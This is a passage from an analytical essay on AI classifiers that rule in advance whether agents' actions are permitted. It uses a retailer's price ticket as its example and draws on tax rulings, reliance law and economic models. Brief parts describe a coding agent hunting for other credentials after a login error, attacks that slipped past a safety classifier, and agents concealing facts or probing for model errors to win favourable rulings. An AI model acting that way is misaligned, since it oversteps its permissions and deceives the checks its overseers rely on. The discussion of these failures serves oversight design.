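Coding agents do not choose whether to consult these classifiers. Claude Code submits every action outside the exempt categories, and Codex must ask whenever it needs to leave the sandbox. If a market left the choice to each agent, the classifier would receive only the cases the agent found doubtful. Anthropic's log of past incidents suggests that this would miss many problems. One agent met a login error and began searching for other credentials, as though this were ordinary problem-solving. A pricing agent could be just as confident about an unlawful ticket. A retailer could instead require a ruling for every ticket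 that contains "was" and exempt tickets that show only the current price.

In the coding tools, the verdict also binds the agent, because the software that runs commands will not run one that the classifier has denied. The user can still run it by hand. Anthropic has since added "hard denies", which are actions the classifier should refuse even if the user asks for them, such as sending secrets outside the organization. A retailer could make verdicts binding in the same way with its own ticket printer, but an agent would usually be free to ignore a trade association's ruling.

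The coding tools are no guide to whether a favourable verdict should bind anyone else, because they have no outside enforcer who might review the action a month later and disagree.

### What the classifier remembers and what it can check

The Quebec system keeps no record of earlier cases, which can make a classifier inconsistent. Bandara and colleagues point out that a language model can give different answers to the same question because it generates text partly at random.

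Past decisions could make the answers steadier, and they can strongly influence them. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave language models a written policy, a borderline request and three similar past cases. In one test, a customer wanted a refund for a video game after three hours of play. The policy guaranteed refunds only for less than two hours of play and left other requests to discretion. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused the refund in all six attempts when the past cases were labeled as denials, and granted it in all six when the same cases were labeled as approvals. Across 65 borderline requests, changing the labels from denials to approvals raised the approval rate by 41.7 percentage points.

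A classifier with a memory would therefore tend to repeat its mistakes. If it wrongly permitted one seven-week coffee ticket, it would be more likely to permit the next. The effect was much weaker (9 points instead of 43, in a separate run) when the past cases closely resembled a different request, so memory would matter most when an agent had already asked about nearly the same plan.

The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. With the decisions hidden, DeepSeek approved requests 26.2 points less often when the past cases deserved approval than when they deserved denial. This may be because a borderline request looks weaker next to strong ones. For example, seven weeks at $10 might look short beside three tickets whose earlier prices had lasted a year.

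A classifier also needs facts about the case it is judging, and the agent may be a poor source of them. Anthropic initially gave its classifier only the user's messages and the agent's commands. It left out the agent's explanations so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also left out the files and web pages the agent had read, because these can contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier did worse on the actions that overstepped the user's wishes. But without them, if the agent cancelled a job, the classifier could not determine whether the agent had looked up the job's number or invented it.

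By August 2026 the classifier was receiving some facts independently of the agent, such as whether a destination for code was public and whether a command might discard unsaved work. Anthropic made these changes after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. The classifier missed 12 per cent of the attacks before the changes and 7 per cent after them.

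A pricing agent could submit its price schedule and ticket file instead of a prose summary, and the classifier could check them against the shop's sales records. That check would reveal a plan to raise the price only at the six quietest branches, even if the agent had not mentioned it. But many retailers would be reluctant to share their sales records with a classifier that their competitors also use.

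### Two accurate descriptions of one ticket

The pricing agent might describe the coffee promotion like this: "Our supplier raised its price, so we charged $10 for seven weeks. We can now reduce the price to $9 and want to tell customers." A competitor might complain: "This shop sold coffee for $8 all year. It charged $10 for seven weeks and now advertises $9 as a saving." Both accounts are true, but the agent leaves out the old $8 price and the competitor leaves out the supplier's increase.

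The function C gives one label to each pair of situation and action, whereas a language model labels a piece of text. The model may therefore give different labels to the agent's and the competitor's descriptions of the same situation and action. If it does, the agent's ruling fails to predict what the enforcers will decide, even though both sides used the same model.

A model's verdict can change even when two descriptions contain the same facts. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested four models on 2,939 personal disputes from an internet forum. Small edits, such as changing an irrelevant detail, altered 7.5 per cent of the verdicts, which was mostly within the models' ordinary inconsistency. Retelling the dispute from a different point of view altered 24.3 per cent. Verdicts on ambiguous disputes were the most likely to change,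 and an agent's queries will often concern ambiguous cases. The format of the question mattered even more. Models given the same dispute under three sets of instructions reached the same verdict all three times in only 35.7 per cent of cases.

People who disagree about a price ticket will also slant their accounts of it. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewrote cases to favour the option that a model had originally rejected, without changing the facts. When they rewrote US Supreme Court cases to stress different values, three small models changed 40 to 49 per cent of their decisions. Neutral paraphrases changed 18 to 25 per cent, so part of the effect was general instability. The three models date from 2024 and the best current ones may be steadier, although Hwang and colleagues found the same pattern in larger models.

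A standard form would remove some of this variation. The agent and the competitor would both enter the ticket's wording, the dated prices, the number of jars sold and any change in the supplier's price. But the competitor may not know the supplier's price, and the agent may not know how shoppers understood the ticket. If the classifier kept the agent's form with the ruling, an enforcer who later got a different verdict could see which answers had changed.

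The agent can also test a ruling before acting on it by describing the plan again as a hostile competitor would. If the classifier permits the coffee ticket under the first description but forbids it under the second, the agent should expect trouble and could simply print "$9".

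## How far a favourable answer can be relied on

Suppose the classifier permits the seven-week coffee ticket and the agent prints it. A month later, an enforcer concludes that the ticket misled shoppers, and the retailer points to the classifier's ruling. The retailer relied on the ruling, which means it acted expecting others to honour the ruling later. The law protects reliance only in some situations, and most of its reasons also apply to a model's rulings.

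### What can undo a letter ruling

Under IRS procedure, an examiner who thinks a private letter ruling is wrong must refer it to the office that issued it. Otherwise, the examiner must apply the ruling.

The company loses the protection if it misstated or left out a fact on which the answer depended, or if the facts at the time of the transaction differ materially from those in the request. In either case the IRS revokes the letter retroactively, and the company owes the tax it would have owed without it. *Exceptional Cases* (Cauble, 2025) points out that an innocent omission counts the same as a deliberate one, so the IRS has less need to investigate motives. These conditions matter because the IRS rules on facts it has not checked. *Private Letter Ruling 202611002* (2026), for example, includes a warning that the agency has verified none of the taxpayer's material.

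A new statute, a Supreme Court decision or a new regulation can also override a letter, and the IRS can revoke one it no longer agrees with. By default, the revocation applies retroactively to every tax year still open to adjustment. But the IRS generally makes an exception if the law has not changed and the company asked about a planned transaction, relied on the letter in good faith and would be harmed by a retroactive change. A company that asked only after completing the transaction does not qualify, because it did not rely on the letter when it acted.

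In February 2026, the IRS revoked a 2019 letter ruling about investment tax credits because it was reconsidering its position. The revocation applied only going forward, so the taxpayer kept the ruling's protection for the past. The legal research site Ezel reproduces the revocation letter in *IRS revokes a 2019 investment-tax-credit ruling, but only going forward* (2026).

Under similar conditions, the retailer could not rely on the ruling on its coffee ticket if the agent had reported seven weeks at $10 but the shop had gone back to $8 for two of them. If seven-week tickets were no longer allowed under a new version of the model, the retailer would have to take the ticket down, but would owe nothing for the days before the update. A competitor could not rely on the ruling, but it could ask the model about its own ticket at almost no cost.

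People also rely on answers that give them no legal protection, such as no-action letters. An SEC rule required public offers to buy securities to stay open for at least twenty business days, and in 1986 the SEC extended it to debt securities. Within two weeks of the change taking effect, SEC staff issued a no-action letter allowing shorter offers for some debt. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Honored in the Breach* describes a market still relying on that letter nearly thirty years later. Lawyers could not give an unqualified opinion that these shorter offers were lawful, because the offers plainly broke the rule.

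### Wrong advice usually does not bind the government

A letter ruling protects a company because the IRS has agreed to honour it, within limits. Most official advice comes with no such promise, and the person who follows it usually bears the loss if it is wrong.

Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with impaired eyesight, received a disability pension that stopped if he earned too much. In 1986 he had the chance to work overtime as a school bus driver, so he asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn. The specialist told him he would lose the pension only if he went over the limit two years in a row, and gave him an official form with the same information. The advice and the form were both out of date, because Congress had cut the period to one year in 1982. Richmond earned $19,936 that year and lost six months of his pension, worth $3,993.

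In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to order the government to pay Richmond a pension for months when the statute denied him one, even though he had relied on a government employee's mistaken advice. The Constitution allows the government to spend money only as Congress has authorized, so enforcing the advice would in effect let the employee overrule Congress. The Court also expected endless claims about what officials had supposedly told people. Agencies would protect themselves by cutting back, so the result might be "not more reliable advice, but less advice", and people who could not afford a lawyer would lose most.

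Justice Marshall, one of two dissenters, wrote that Richmond had asked the right questions and relied on the answers, and that ruling for him would be fairer. The majority limited its decision to claims for public money and left open whether anyone could hold the government to its advice in other kinds of cases.

### A defence against punishment

Courts are more sympathetic to people whom the government tries to punish for following its advice. In *Raley v. Ohio* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1959), a state commission investigating subversive activities had led witnesses to believe they could refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them. They refused, and Ohio prosecuted them. The state's highest court upheld the convictions because a statute the commission never mentioned gave witnesses immunity, so they had no right to stay silent. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the convictions of three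 witnesses, calling such treatment "an indefensible sort of entrapment by the State". It split evenly over a fourth, whom the commission had directly ordered to say where he lived, so that conviction stood.

The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, a template that many US states have used for their criminal laws, contains a similar defence. It covers a person who reasonably relies on an official statement of the law that later turns out to be wrong. The statement must appear in a statute, a court decision, an administrative order or permission, or an official interpretation by the body responsible for that law. The defendant must prove that the defence applies.

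These conditions can be strict. The notes to Hawaii's version, *Ignorance or mistake of law; belief that conduct not legally prohibited* (Hawaii Revised Statutes), record a 1996 decision that a 911 operator was not the responsible official. *The Mistake of Law Defense and an Unconstitutional Provision* (Chin, Fontaine and colleagues, 2014) reports that the federal appeals court for the western states also requires the official to have known all the relevant facts.

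Ignorance of the law is normally no excuse, partly because courts struggle to test a claim of ignorance and partly because excusing it would reward people for not finding out. Neither reason applies to someone who relied on an answer from the responsible official. A court can examine what the official said, and allowing reliance as a defence encourages people to ask. Chin and colleagues add that without this defence, a corrupt government could tell its opponents that something was legal and then jail them for doing it.

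The two decisions are compatible because Richmond wanted money that the statute denied him, whereas the Ohio witnesses wanted only to avoid punishment. If enforcers drew the same distinction for the coffee ticket, the retailer would escape the $100,000 penalty but would have to take the ticket down and could have to refund shoppers. A US court would probably not give the retailer even this much protection for relying on a trade association's model, because the association is not legally responsible for consumer law. A government agency would first have to adopt the model's answers as its own.

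### Automated answers from government agencies

Government agencies already give millions of people automated answers about the law without promising to honour them. The IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant, which opened to the public in 2010 and received more than five million visits in 2020, takes users through a fixed series of questions and then displays an answer about their own taxes. For *Automated Agencies* (2023), Blank and Osofsky tested this tool and Emma, the US immigration service's chatbot, and interviewed officials responsible for such systems. The tax tool was often accurate on simple matters such as filing deadlines, but it also reduced complicated or unsettled law to a plain yes or no.

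In one example, a car salesman wants to know whether he can deduct the cost of a business degree. Courts have decided such cases both ways. The tool asked a few yes-or-no questions and answered that the cost was deductible. If the salesman claims the deduction, the IRS can still challenge it, because the tool's answer does not bind the agency. He may also face a negligence penalty, because one of the defences requires support from a fixed list of legal authorities that does not include the tool. Cauble thinks he could still cite the answer as some evidence of good faith.

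The tool can also be wrong in the other direction. Blank and Osofsky describe a student whose swimming scholarship required her to compete. The tool's answer was that the scholarship was taxable, although a 1977 IRS ruling exempts athletic scholarships that the university would continue if the student could not compete. A family that follows the answer may pay tax it does not owe and never find out. Protecting people who rely on the tool's answers cannot help this family, because nobody will accuse it of wrongdoing.

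Emma's mistakes included answering too narrowly. When Blank and Osofsky asked whether a permanent resident could leave the country for eight months, Emma replied that trips of under a year usually do not affect resident status, but did not mention that being away for more than six months can interfere with a later application for citizenship. A ruling on only the "was" price rule could mislead a retailer in the same way if the ticket broke another rule.

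Even professionals use guidance that does not bind the IRS. When Cauble asked 143 tax preparers which sources they would consult on a client's question, 59 per cent mentioned informal IRS guidance or the agency's website without prompting. In *Richmond*, the Court argued that free advice mattered most to people of limited means. They may also suffer most when it is wrong, since they are less likely to have an adviser who would notice. In a 2021 survey, lower-income taxpayers were more likely to trust the IRS to help them understand their obligations.

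Blank and Osofsky would let people rely more on guidance that is the same for everyone than on answers tailored to what a user enters, because a tailored answer depends on the quality of that information. Cauble objects that the IRS tax tool's answers are not really tailored. The IRS wrote every question and every possible answer, so it could foresee each result. A language model's operator cannot foresee every result. But a model can accept a full description of the facts, as the IRS does for a letter ruling, whereas the tax tool accepts only answers to its preset questions.

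#### Two chatbots that gave wrong answers

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023. In March 2024, The Markup reported that it was wrongly telling users that employers could take a share of their workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash. A restaurant owner who took tips on this advice would still have owed them to the workers. The city kept the chatbot online and strengthened the warning that its answers were not legal advice.

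In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for a wrong answer from its chatbot. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about reduced fares after the death of a grandmother. According to the chatbot, customers could claim the discount up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, but a page of the airline's website linked in the answer ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's answer. The tribunal disagreed, saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the website against another, and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The decision places liability on the company that chose to use the chatbot, though it does not bind other courts.

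### Three rules for a model's "permitted"

A group that adopts a classifier should decide in advance how far its rulings protect the requester. This matters especially when customers and trading partners enforce the rules, because a court cannot normally order them to keep buying from a retailer they distrust.

How far an agent can rely on a favourable ruling matters only if an enforcer later disagrees with it, perhaps because someone discovers a fact the agent left out or a human panel overrules the model.

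Two retailers could both receive a "permitted" ruling. One describes its seven-week ticket fully, but the model makes a mistake. The other does not disclose that it charges $10 only at its six quietest branches. The group could give rulings full protection, no protection, or a rebuttable presumption, under which enforcers accept the ruling unless they can show that the agent withheld a material fact.

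| Rule | Who pays if the model misjudged a full description | Who pays if the agent hid the quiet branches |
|---|---|---|
| Full protection | Shoppers | Shoppers |
| No protection | The retailer | The retailer |
| Rebuttable presumption | Shoppers, unless the retailer must refund them | The retailer, if an enforcer finds the omission |

Full protection lets the agent go ahead after any favourable ruling without considering the rule again. This gives certainty to honest retailers, including small ones that could not survive a $100,000 penalty. But an agent trying to make money would gain by leaving out awkward facts, or by searching for questions that the model gets wrong.

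With no protection, a ruling is only a forecast, and the agent must still weigh the $20,000 gain against the chance of a penalty. At the earlier example's error rate of about one in 580, the expected penalty is about $172, so the ruling is useful for routine tickets. In a close case, the agent might still drop a promotion that was probably lawful. The lack of protection does give the agent a reason to be candid, because hiding facts from the classifier only makes the forecast worse.

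The rebuttable presumption is probably the best of the three, because it protects honest requesters without rewarding concealment. Like a letter ruling, it should also fail if the agent misstated a fact or departed from the plan it described. An honest agent would then work on describing its plan completely and keeping to it. A dishonest agent would still profit from the $20,000 promotion if the chance of discovery were below one in five, so somebody has to check descriptions against sales records.

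A model also makes it easier to find out whether a missing fact was material. Enforcers could add the fact to the saved query and rerun it on the same version of the model. If the ruling changed from "permitted" to "forbidden", the fact probably mattered. They would have to repeat the test several times and compare the results with those from adding a harmless fact, because a change of wording alone can alter a model's ruling.

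Agents could try to exploit this rule too. One might submit thousands of pages so that nobody could accuse it of withholding anything, although a standard form with limited space would make this harder. Another might avoid looking up facts that could lead to an unfavourable ruling. The rule should therefore also cover facts that the agent could easily have found, such as the retailer's sales at each branch.

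The presumption still leaves shoppers with a loss when the model misjudges a full description. The retailer could refund them without paying a penalty, or the model's operator could compensate them, as Air Canada had to compensate its customer. If one favourable ruling in 580 were wrong and each error cost shoppers $20,000, the operator would need to charge about $34 for every favourable ruling. That is far less than the IRS charges, but too much for a ticket worth a few dollars. The operator might then refuse to answer close questions. The Supreme Court similarly feared that agencies would give less advice if they had to pay for their mistakes.

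## How advance answers change compliance

An advance answer affects compliance only if it changes what the agent does. *Legal Advice about Contemplated Acts* (Shavell, 1988) models this for people who consult a lawyer before acting. In the model, a person acts if the gain exceeds the expected sanction. The value of advice is the chance that it changes the decision, multiplied by what the person gains from the change, and the person buys advice if it costs less than its value.

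Suppose an act would earn an agent 100, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the rule forbids it. The agent can ask a classifier that is always right. The value of the answer depends on the sanction the agent expects for a forbidden act, allowing for the chance that nobody notices.

| Expected sanction for a forbidden act | Without an answer | With an answer | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
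| 500 | Refrains and earns 0 | Acts only if permitted and earns 70 on average | 70 |
| 200 | Acts and earns 40 on average | Acts only if permitted and earns 70 on average | 30 |
| 80 | Acts and earns 76 on average | Acts either way and earns 76 on average | 0 |

At a sanction of 500, an agent without the classifier's answer doesn't act, so it never breaks the rule. With the answer, it acts in the seven cases out of ten where the act is lawful. At 200, the uninformed agent takes the risk and breaks the rule three times in ten, and the answer prevents all of those violations. At 80, breaking the rule still leaves the agent 20 better off, so it acts whatever the classifier answers.

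More generally, let g be the gain, p the probability that the rule forbids the act, and s the expected sanction. An answer is then worth:

- 0 if s ≤ g
- p(s − g) if g < s ≤ g/p
- (1 − p)g if s > g/p

In the example, an uninformed agent refrains when the sanction exceeds g/p, which is about 333. A reliable ruling on the retailer's $20,000 promotion, which carries a $100,000 penalty for a breach, would be worth $12,000 if the chance of a breach were 15 per cent and $15,000 if it were 25 per cent.

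Real classifiers make mistakes, and the effect of a mistake also depends on the sanction. Suppose the classifier wrongly permits one forbidden act in ten but never blocks a lawful one. At a sanction of 200, violations fall from 30 in every 100 cases to 3. At a sanction of 500, violations rise from none to 3 because the agent now acts in cases it would otherwise have avoided. Seventy lawful acts also go ahead, so a group that counted only violations would wrongly conclude that the rulings had done only harm.

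A lawyer can tell a client whether an act is lawful, and also how likely and how large the sanctions are. *Legal Advice* (Shavell, 1998) counts this information about sanctions as part of legal advice. It can reduce compliance. If the agent facing a sanction of 200 learned that enforcers notice violations less than half as often as it had thought, the expected sanction would fall below 100, and the agent would go ahead even after an unfavourable ruling. A group that wants its classifier to improve compliance should therefore let it answer questions about the rule, but not about the chance of getting caught.

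### Advice that helps the requester more than everyone else

An answer's value to the agent can differ from its value to society. Suppose the forbidden act, which gains the agent 100, harms other people by 120. Preventing it then leaves society 20 better off. At a sanction of 200, the answer prevents the act 30 per cent of the time, so it is worth 6 to society but 30 to the agent. Most of the agent's gain comes from avoiding the sanction.

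Kaplow and Shavell (1992), in *Private versus Socially Optimal Provision of Ex Ante Legal Advice*, used the standard economic model of accidents to ask when people would seek more advice than is good for society. In this model, people seek the right amount of advice about their true liability when they must pay for whatever harm they cause (strict liability), but too much when they pay only if they took too little care (negligence).

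Advice can also reveal mistakes the legal system is likely to make. Kaplow and Shavell found that people seek too much of this advice under both kinds of liability. In the coffee example, a retailer might learn that the classifier accepts a price charged only at the six quietest branches. Knowing this is worth up to $20,000 to the retailer, and its only effect on shoppers is that more of them see a misleading ticket.

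A lawyer can explain a rule without explaining how judges tend to misread it. But if the same model answers questions in advance and judges the actions later, each answer reveals both the rule and the model's mistakes. Cheap queries remove the expense of excessive advice, but not the harm from discovered mistakes, which can grow if agents ask many questions to find them.

### Vague standards

With a standard such as "reasonable period", the agent must decide how cautious to be as well as whether to act. Suppose a court might require the retailer to charge $10 for anywhere from zero to sixteen weeks, with every length equally likely. Each week of waiting costs the retailer $1,000 and lowers the chance of a breach by 6.25 percentage points.

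Each week of waiting costs the agent $1,000. If the penalty is $100,000, each week also saves $6,250 in expected penalties, so the agent waits the full sixteen weeks. If the penalty is $10,000, each week saves only $625, so the agent does not wait at all. If the agent knew that the court would require eight weeks, it would wait exactly eight weeks under either penalty, because the $8,000 cost of waiting is less than both. The same uncertainty can therefore make an agent too cautious or not cautious enough.

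Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, derived a general condition for each result. In their model, x measures how far someone pushes risky conduct, and x* is the best level for society. L(x) is the expected harm to others, and F(x) is the chance that the court sets the legal limit below x. A violator pays for all of the harm. At x*, the private gain from pushing slightly further is

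[1 − F(x*)] L′(x*) − F′(x*) L(x*)

where L′ and F′ are the rates at which harm and the chance of liability increase. The part before the minus sign is extra harm that the person expects not to pay for, because the court may find no violation. It encourages people to go too far. The part after the minus sign is the added risk of having to pay for everything, which holds them back. People undercomply if the total is positive and overcomply if it is negative.

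The penalty rule can determine how uncertainty affects compliance. If courts charge a violator only for the harm beyond what lawful conduct would have caused, a slight violation brings almost no penalty. That removes the part of the formula that encourages caution, so uncertainty leads only to undercompliance. Calfee and Craswell show that doubling a penalty when only half of violators pay it, as economists usually advise, works only in special cases, and that the best multiplier may even be less than one when people are already too cautious.

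#### Does more certainty mean more compliance?

Raskolnikov (2017), in *Probabilistic Compliance*, objects that regulators usually don't know the best level of conduct for society. For example, nobody has worked out the ideal number of weeks for a coffee price. Raskolnikov measures compliance by the probability that the relevant authority would find the conduct lawful. In simulations, greater certainty generally raised this probability, even when people put less effort into complying. The retailer that cuts its wait from sixteen weeks to eight after learning the rule makes less effort but still obeys the law.

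Regulators sometimes keep a rule vague because they believe uncertainty scares people away from its limits. Raskolnikov thinks this is mostly mistaken, although the simulations don't prove it. There is still some evidence that vagueness can deter people. Lawsky (2013), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Tax Law*, points out that taxpayers don't know the probability of an audit, and that many people dislike unknown probabilities more than known risks. In one experiment Lawsky cites, people who faced low fines and had only vague information about audits reported nearly as much income as people who faced high fines. A pricing agent that only multiplied each penalty by its estimated probability would lack this extra caution.

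Businesses often accept less favourable rules to get clear ones. Baker and Raskolnikov's *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* describes large, well-advised companies that lobby for such rules. The coffee example shows why. With a penalty of $100,000 and a vague standard, the retailer spends $16,000 on waiting. A clear twelve-week rule would cost it only $12,000, even though the average requirement under the vague standard is eight weeks.

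Advice can also create a false sense of certainty. Raskolnikov describes a tax rule that applies if a company transfers "substantially all" of its assets. Lawyers first advise that 80 per cent should be enough. If the government does not challenge those deals, the lawyers become confident about 80 per cent and begin to approve smaller transfers, although the law has not changed. In an extreme case in Raskolnikov's model, this drift reduces the chance that a client's position is lawful from 91 per cent to 19 per cent. Raskolnikov calls this part of the argument somewhat speculative because it rests on experience in legal practice and conversations with other experts.

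A classifier that the enforcers also use would limit this drift, because every requester would get the official reading instead of a lawyer's guess. But a classifier with access to its past rulings could also drift, since one generous ruling on a seven-week ticket could lead to another on a six-week ticket.

### Why taxpayers seldom ask

Hadfield (2012) wrote that it is effectively impossible for almost anyone in the United States except large organizations to get advice before acting. Yet even taxpayers who can afford an official answer rarely request one. Givati counted 1,436 private letter rulings in 2007, while taxpayers disputed what they owed in 79,479 internal IRS appeals and 30,869 court cases filed that year.

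Cost explains only part of this. The IRS charged nothing for a ruling until 1987, and it still charged little in 1989, when it issued 3,920. The number of rulings stayed roughly constant from 1993 to 2006, although the fee rose. Companies with a doubtful transaction usually pay for legal research anyway, so preparing a request may not add much cost.

Givati's main explanation is that asking for a ruling weakens the taxpayer's position. Suppose a company will go ahead with a transaction however it is taxed, and there is an even chance that it owes an extra $100,000. If it asks for a ruling, it expects to pay $50,000. If it doesn't ask and the IRS audits 1 per cent of returns, which Givati gives as a typical rate, it expects to pay $500 plus any penalties. The IRS audits some industries far more often, but an auditor may still miss the doubtful point, whereas a request draws attention to it.

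The company may also prefer local auditors to the national office specialists who write the rulings, because local auditors make more mistakes. Mistakes benefit the company on balance, since it can appeal the ones that raise its tax and keep quiet about the ones that lower it.

The IRS is more cautious about favourable rulings because it publishes the letters. Other taxpayers can read them and expect similar treatment, so one generous ruling may cost the government a lot of revenue. An auditor's concession carries less of this risk because it stays private.

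Finally, a company that has completed the transaction can no longer avoid the tax by cancelling it, so the IRS knows that the company will probably appeal against an unfavourable decision. If the IRS does not want to go to court, it may give in. A company that asks beforehand can only threaten to cancel the transaction. That threat works if the IRS would collect less tax from whatever the company did instead, but often it would not.

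The other advantage of asking is protection from penalties. Givati considers this advantage small, because a taxpayer who chooses one of several reasonable readings of the law faces little risk of a penalty. In Shavell's terms, this taxpayer is like the agent that expects a sanction of 80 and has no use for an answer.

#### What a tax authority gains by answering

In *Boon or Bane?* (2015), Diller, Kortebusch and colleagues added the tax authority to the model. A company decides whether to invest and whether to buy a ruling first, and the authority sets the fee with the company's reasoning in mind. In the basic version, the authority's best fee is higher than the company is willing to pay, so no company asks for a ruling. The fee is high because the authority may lose revenue by answering. A company that would have invested and paid some tax without a ruling can cancel the investment after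 an unfavourable one and pay nothing.

The result changes if the request helps the authority. An applicant's documents may make a later audit much cheaper or reveal doubtful issues that an auditor would have missed. A ruling may also encourage an investment that would not otherwise happen. Diller and colleagues found that in these cases the authority may set a fee that companies will pay. The main results hold whether the authority wants to maximize its own revenue or society's total wealth.

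A later model allows a negative fee, which means paying companies to ask. Chen, Hieber and Sureth-Sloane (2025), in *How Much to Pay for Tax Certainty?*, found that paying them can be beneficial because certainty encourages riskier investments. They also found that companies with low or high risk aversion would pay more for certainty than companies in between. A single fee would therefore exclude some companies for reasons that have little to do with how much they need an answer.

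Tax rulings are popular in some places. Diller and colleagues point to Luxembourg, where documents leaked in 2014 revealed tax agreements for more than 350 companies, including Amazon, Ikea and Disney. Many of these companies had little reason to invest in Luxembourg apart from the tax treatment, so they needed to be sure of it in advance, and Luxembourg wanted to attract them. An organization that sold classifier rulings to retailers could have a similar motive to be generous, especially if retailers could switch to a more lenient competitor.

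### When a query is cheap and private

A fast, inexpensive model removes the fee and the delay. The other reasons Givati gives for not asking for a ruling may remain, depending mostly on who can see the query.

| Reason not to ask | If only the requester sees the query | If enforcers also see it |
|---|---|---|
| Fee and delay | Almost disappears | Almost disappears |
| Asking leads to an inspection | Disappears | Remains |
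| Asking draws attention to a doubtful issue | Disappears | Remains |
| Specialists answer, but less expert auditors enforce | Disappears if one model does both | Disappears if one model does both |
| A favourable answer becomes a precedent | Disappears unless the model uses past rulings | Remains if others can cite the ruling |
| Acting first puts pressure on enforcers | Remains | Remains |

Enforcers are still under pressure because a boycott would hurt them. Once a supermarket chain has printed misleading tickets in every branch, its customers and suppliers may rather overlook the tickets than boycott the chain. A private query beforehand would not have committed these customers and suppliers to anything.

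Keeping queries private would encourage more agents to ask, but would also let them choose which answers to reveal. The retailer must show the enforcers a favourable ruling to rely on it later, but has no reason to show them an unfavourable one. The IRS limits this problem by generally telling its examiners about withdrawn requests. A group using a classifier could keep every query sealed unless someone challenged the conduct, and then unseal all the retailer's queries about that ticket. An honest retailer could still ask freely, but ignoring an unfavourable answer would risk exposure.

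#### Deliberate ignorance

An agent may prefer not to ask for a ruling, even a free one, if enforcers punish knowing violations more harshly than accidental ones. In the earlier example, the act earns 100 and has a 30 per cent chance of being unlawful. Suppose the expected sanction is 80 if the agent did not know the act was forbidden and 200 if it did.

An agent that acts without asking earns 76 on average. An agent that asks earns 100 if the act is lawful. If the answer is "forbidden", it gives up the act rather than face the sanction of 200, so its average earnings across both cases are 70. The agent therefore earns 6 more on average by not asking, and when it doesn't ask, it breaks the rule three times in ten.

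If an agent could easily have asked, the group can remove this advantage by treating the agent as though it knew the answer. The expected sanction is then 200 either way. Acting without asking earns only 40 on average, so the agent asks and the violations stop. This would be unfair to someone who had to pay the IRS $43,700 for an answer, but it is reasonable when a query takes seconds and costs almost nothing.

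The rule is harder to apply when an agent does not realize it has a question. It also gives the classifier more power, because an honest trader who never consulted it would face a heavier penalty for a mistake. The group could limit the rule to clearly defined cases, such as tickets that contain the word "was", and require a query for each. Then nobody would have to investigate whether the retailer's ignorance was deliberate.

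When queries are private, an agent can ask whether an act is allowed, learn that it is forbidden, and later claim that it never asked. Lying this way has no benefit if the penalty is the same whether or not the agent knew. Otherwise, the classifier needs a record of who asked what.

### Experiments with agents that can see the rule

No economic model shows whether AI agents will use information about a rule. Three experiments compare agents that have this information, or a way to find it, with agents that have neither.

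#### A visible rule in a berry game

*Altared Environments* reports an experiment in which sixteen agents, which were small neural networks rather than language models, learned a simple computer game by trial and error. They could plant and eat berries of three colours. Half the agents got extra points for red berries and half for green. Berries ripened faster if most plants were the same colour, so all the agents could do better by growing a single colour. But planting earned no points, which gave each agent a reason to leave the work to others.

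An agent could also "zap" another agent, which cost the target 10 points. The experiment compared three conditions:

- **No rule.** Zapping cost the zapper nothing and earned it nothing.
- **Hidden rule.** An agent gained 10 points by zapping one that had not planted red berries, and lost 10 by zapping one that had. Nothing in the game displayed the rule.
- **Visible rule.** The points were the same, but an "altar" in the middle of the map displayed a red berry. An agent that stepped on the altar kept the image in its memory.

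Without a rule, the agents never settled on one colour. After training with either the hidden or the visible rule, over 95 per cent of the berries were the same colour halfway through a game. Most of the benefit therefore came from the points for correct punishment, which both groups received. But agents with the visible rule (the altar) earned more throughout training, and fewer of them planted the wrong colour or stopped planting. They also learned to punish violators more often, whereas agents with the hidden rule gradually stopped punishing.

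These results support Hadfield and Weingast's view that a public classification helps people coordinate punishment. But the game rewarded agents for punishing correctly, so the results don't test the hardest part of that theory, its explanation of why anyone would punish when doing so leaves them worse off. The altar also showed one fixed and obvious rule, and agents could not use it to check whether a particular plan was allowed.

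#### Finding out which authority matters

A ruling is useful only if it comes from the source that enforcers follow. *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an agent built on GPT-4 could identify that source. The agent joined a farming village where one or more chieftains announced which fruit everyone should harvest. The other villagers followed fixed scripts and criticized anyone who chose the wrong fruit.

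Some versions of the newcomer agent had what Sarkar and colleagues call a normative module. Before each action, the module had the agent predict whether the villagers would criticize the action and whether each chieftain would disapprove. The agent then gave more weight to chieftains whose judgments matched the villagers' behaviour. These predictions resemble advance queries, except that the agent answered the questions itself.

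In one experiment, a single chieftain told everyone to pick apples, and the villagers ignored the order. The newcomer with the module almost completely stopped picking apples when there were five villagers, but often obeyed the chieftain when there was only one villager. Without the module, the newcomer kept picking many apples despite the criticism. In another experiment, there were several chieftains, and all the villagers followed the same one. The newcomer with the module chose that chieftain's fruit at least 90 per cent of the time in every setting, while the newcomer without it often failed to.

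Each setting had only three trials, and the villagers never changed their minds. Sarkar and colleagues did not examine what the villagers gained or lost by criticizing. Still, the problem would arise in a market with several classifiers. If the retailer's agent asks one model and the retailer's customers trust another, a favourable answer from the first will not prevent a boycott.

#### Learning a rule or being told it

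In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps to tell an agent the rule. They placed a newcomer in simulated places such as a café or a clothing shop, with five to nine other agents. The newcomer had two goals, such as reaching a counter and then leaving through a door. It also had to obey a hidden norm, such as using only certain doors or queuing in a zigzag. The norms were arbitrary so that a model could not rely on customs it already knew.

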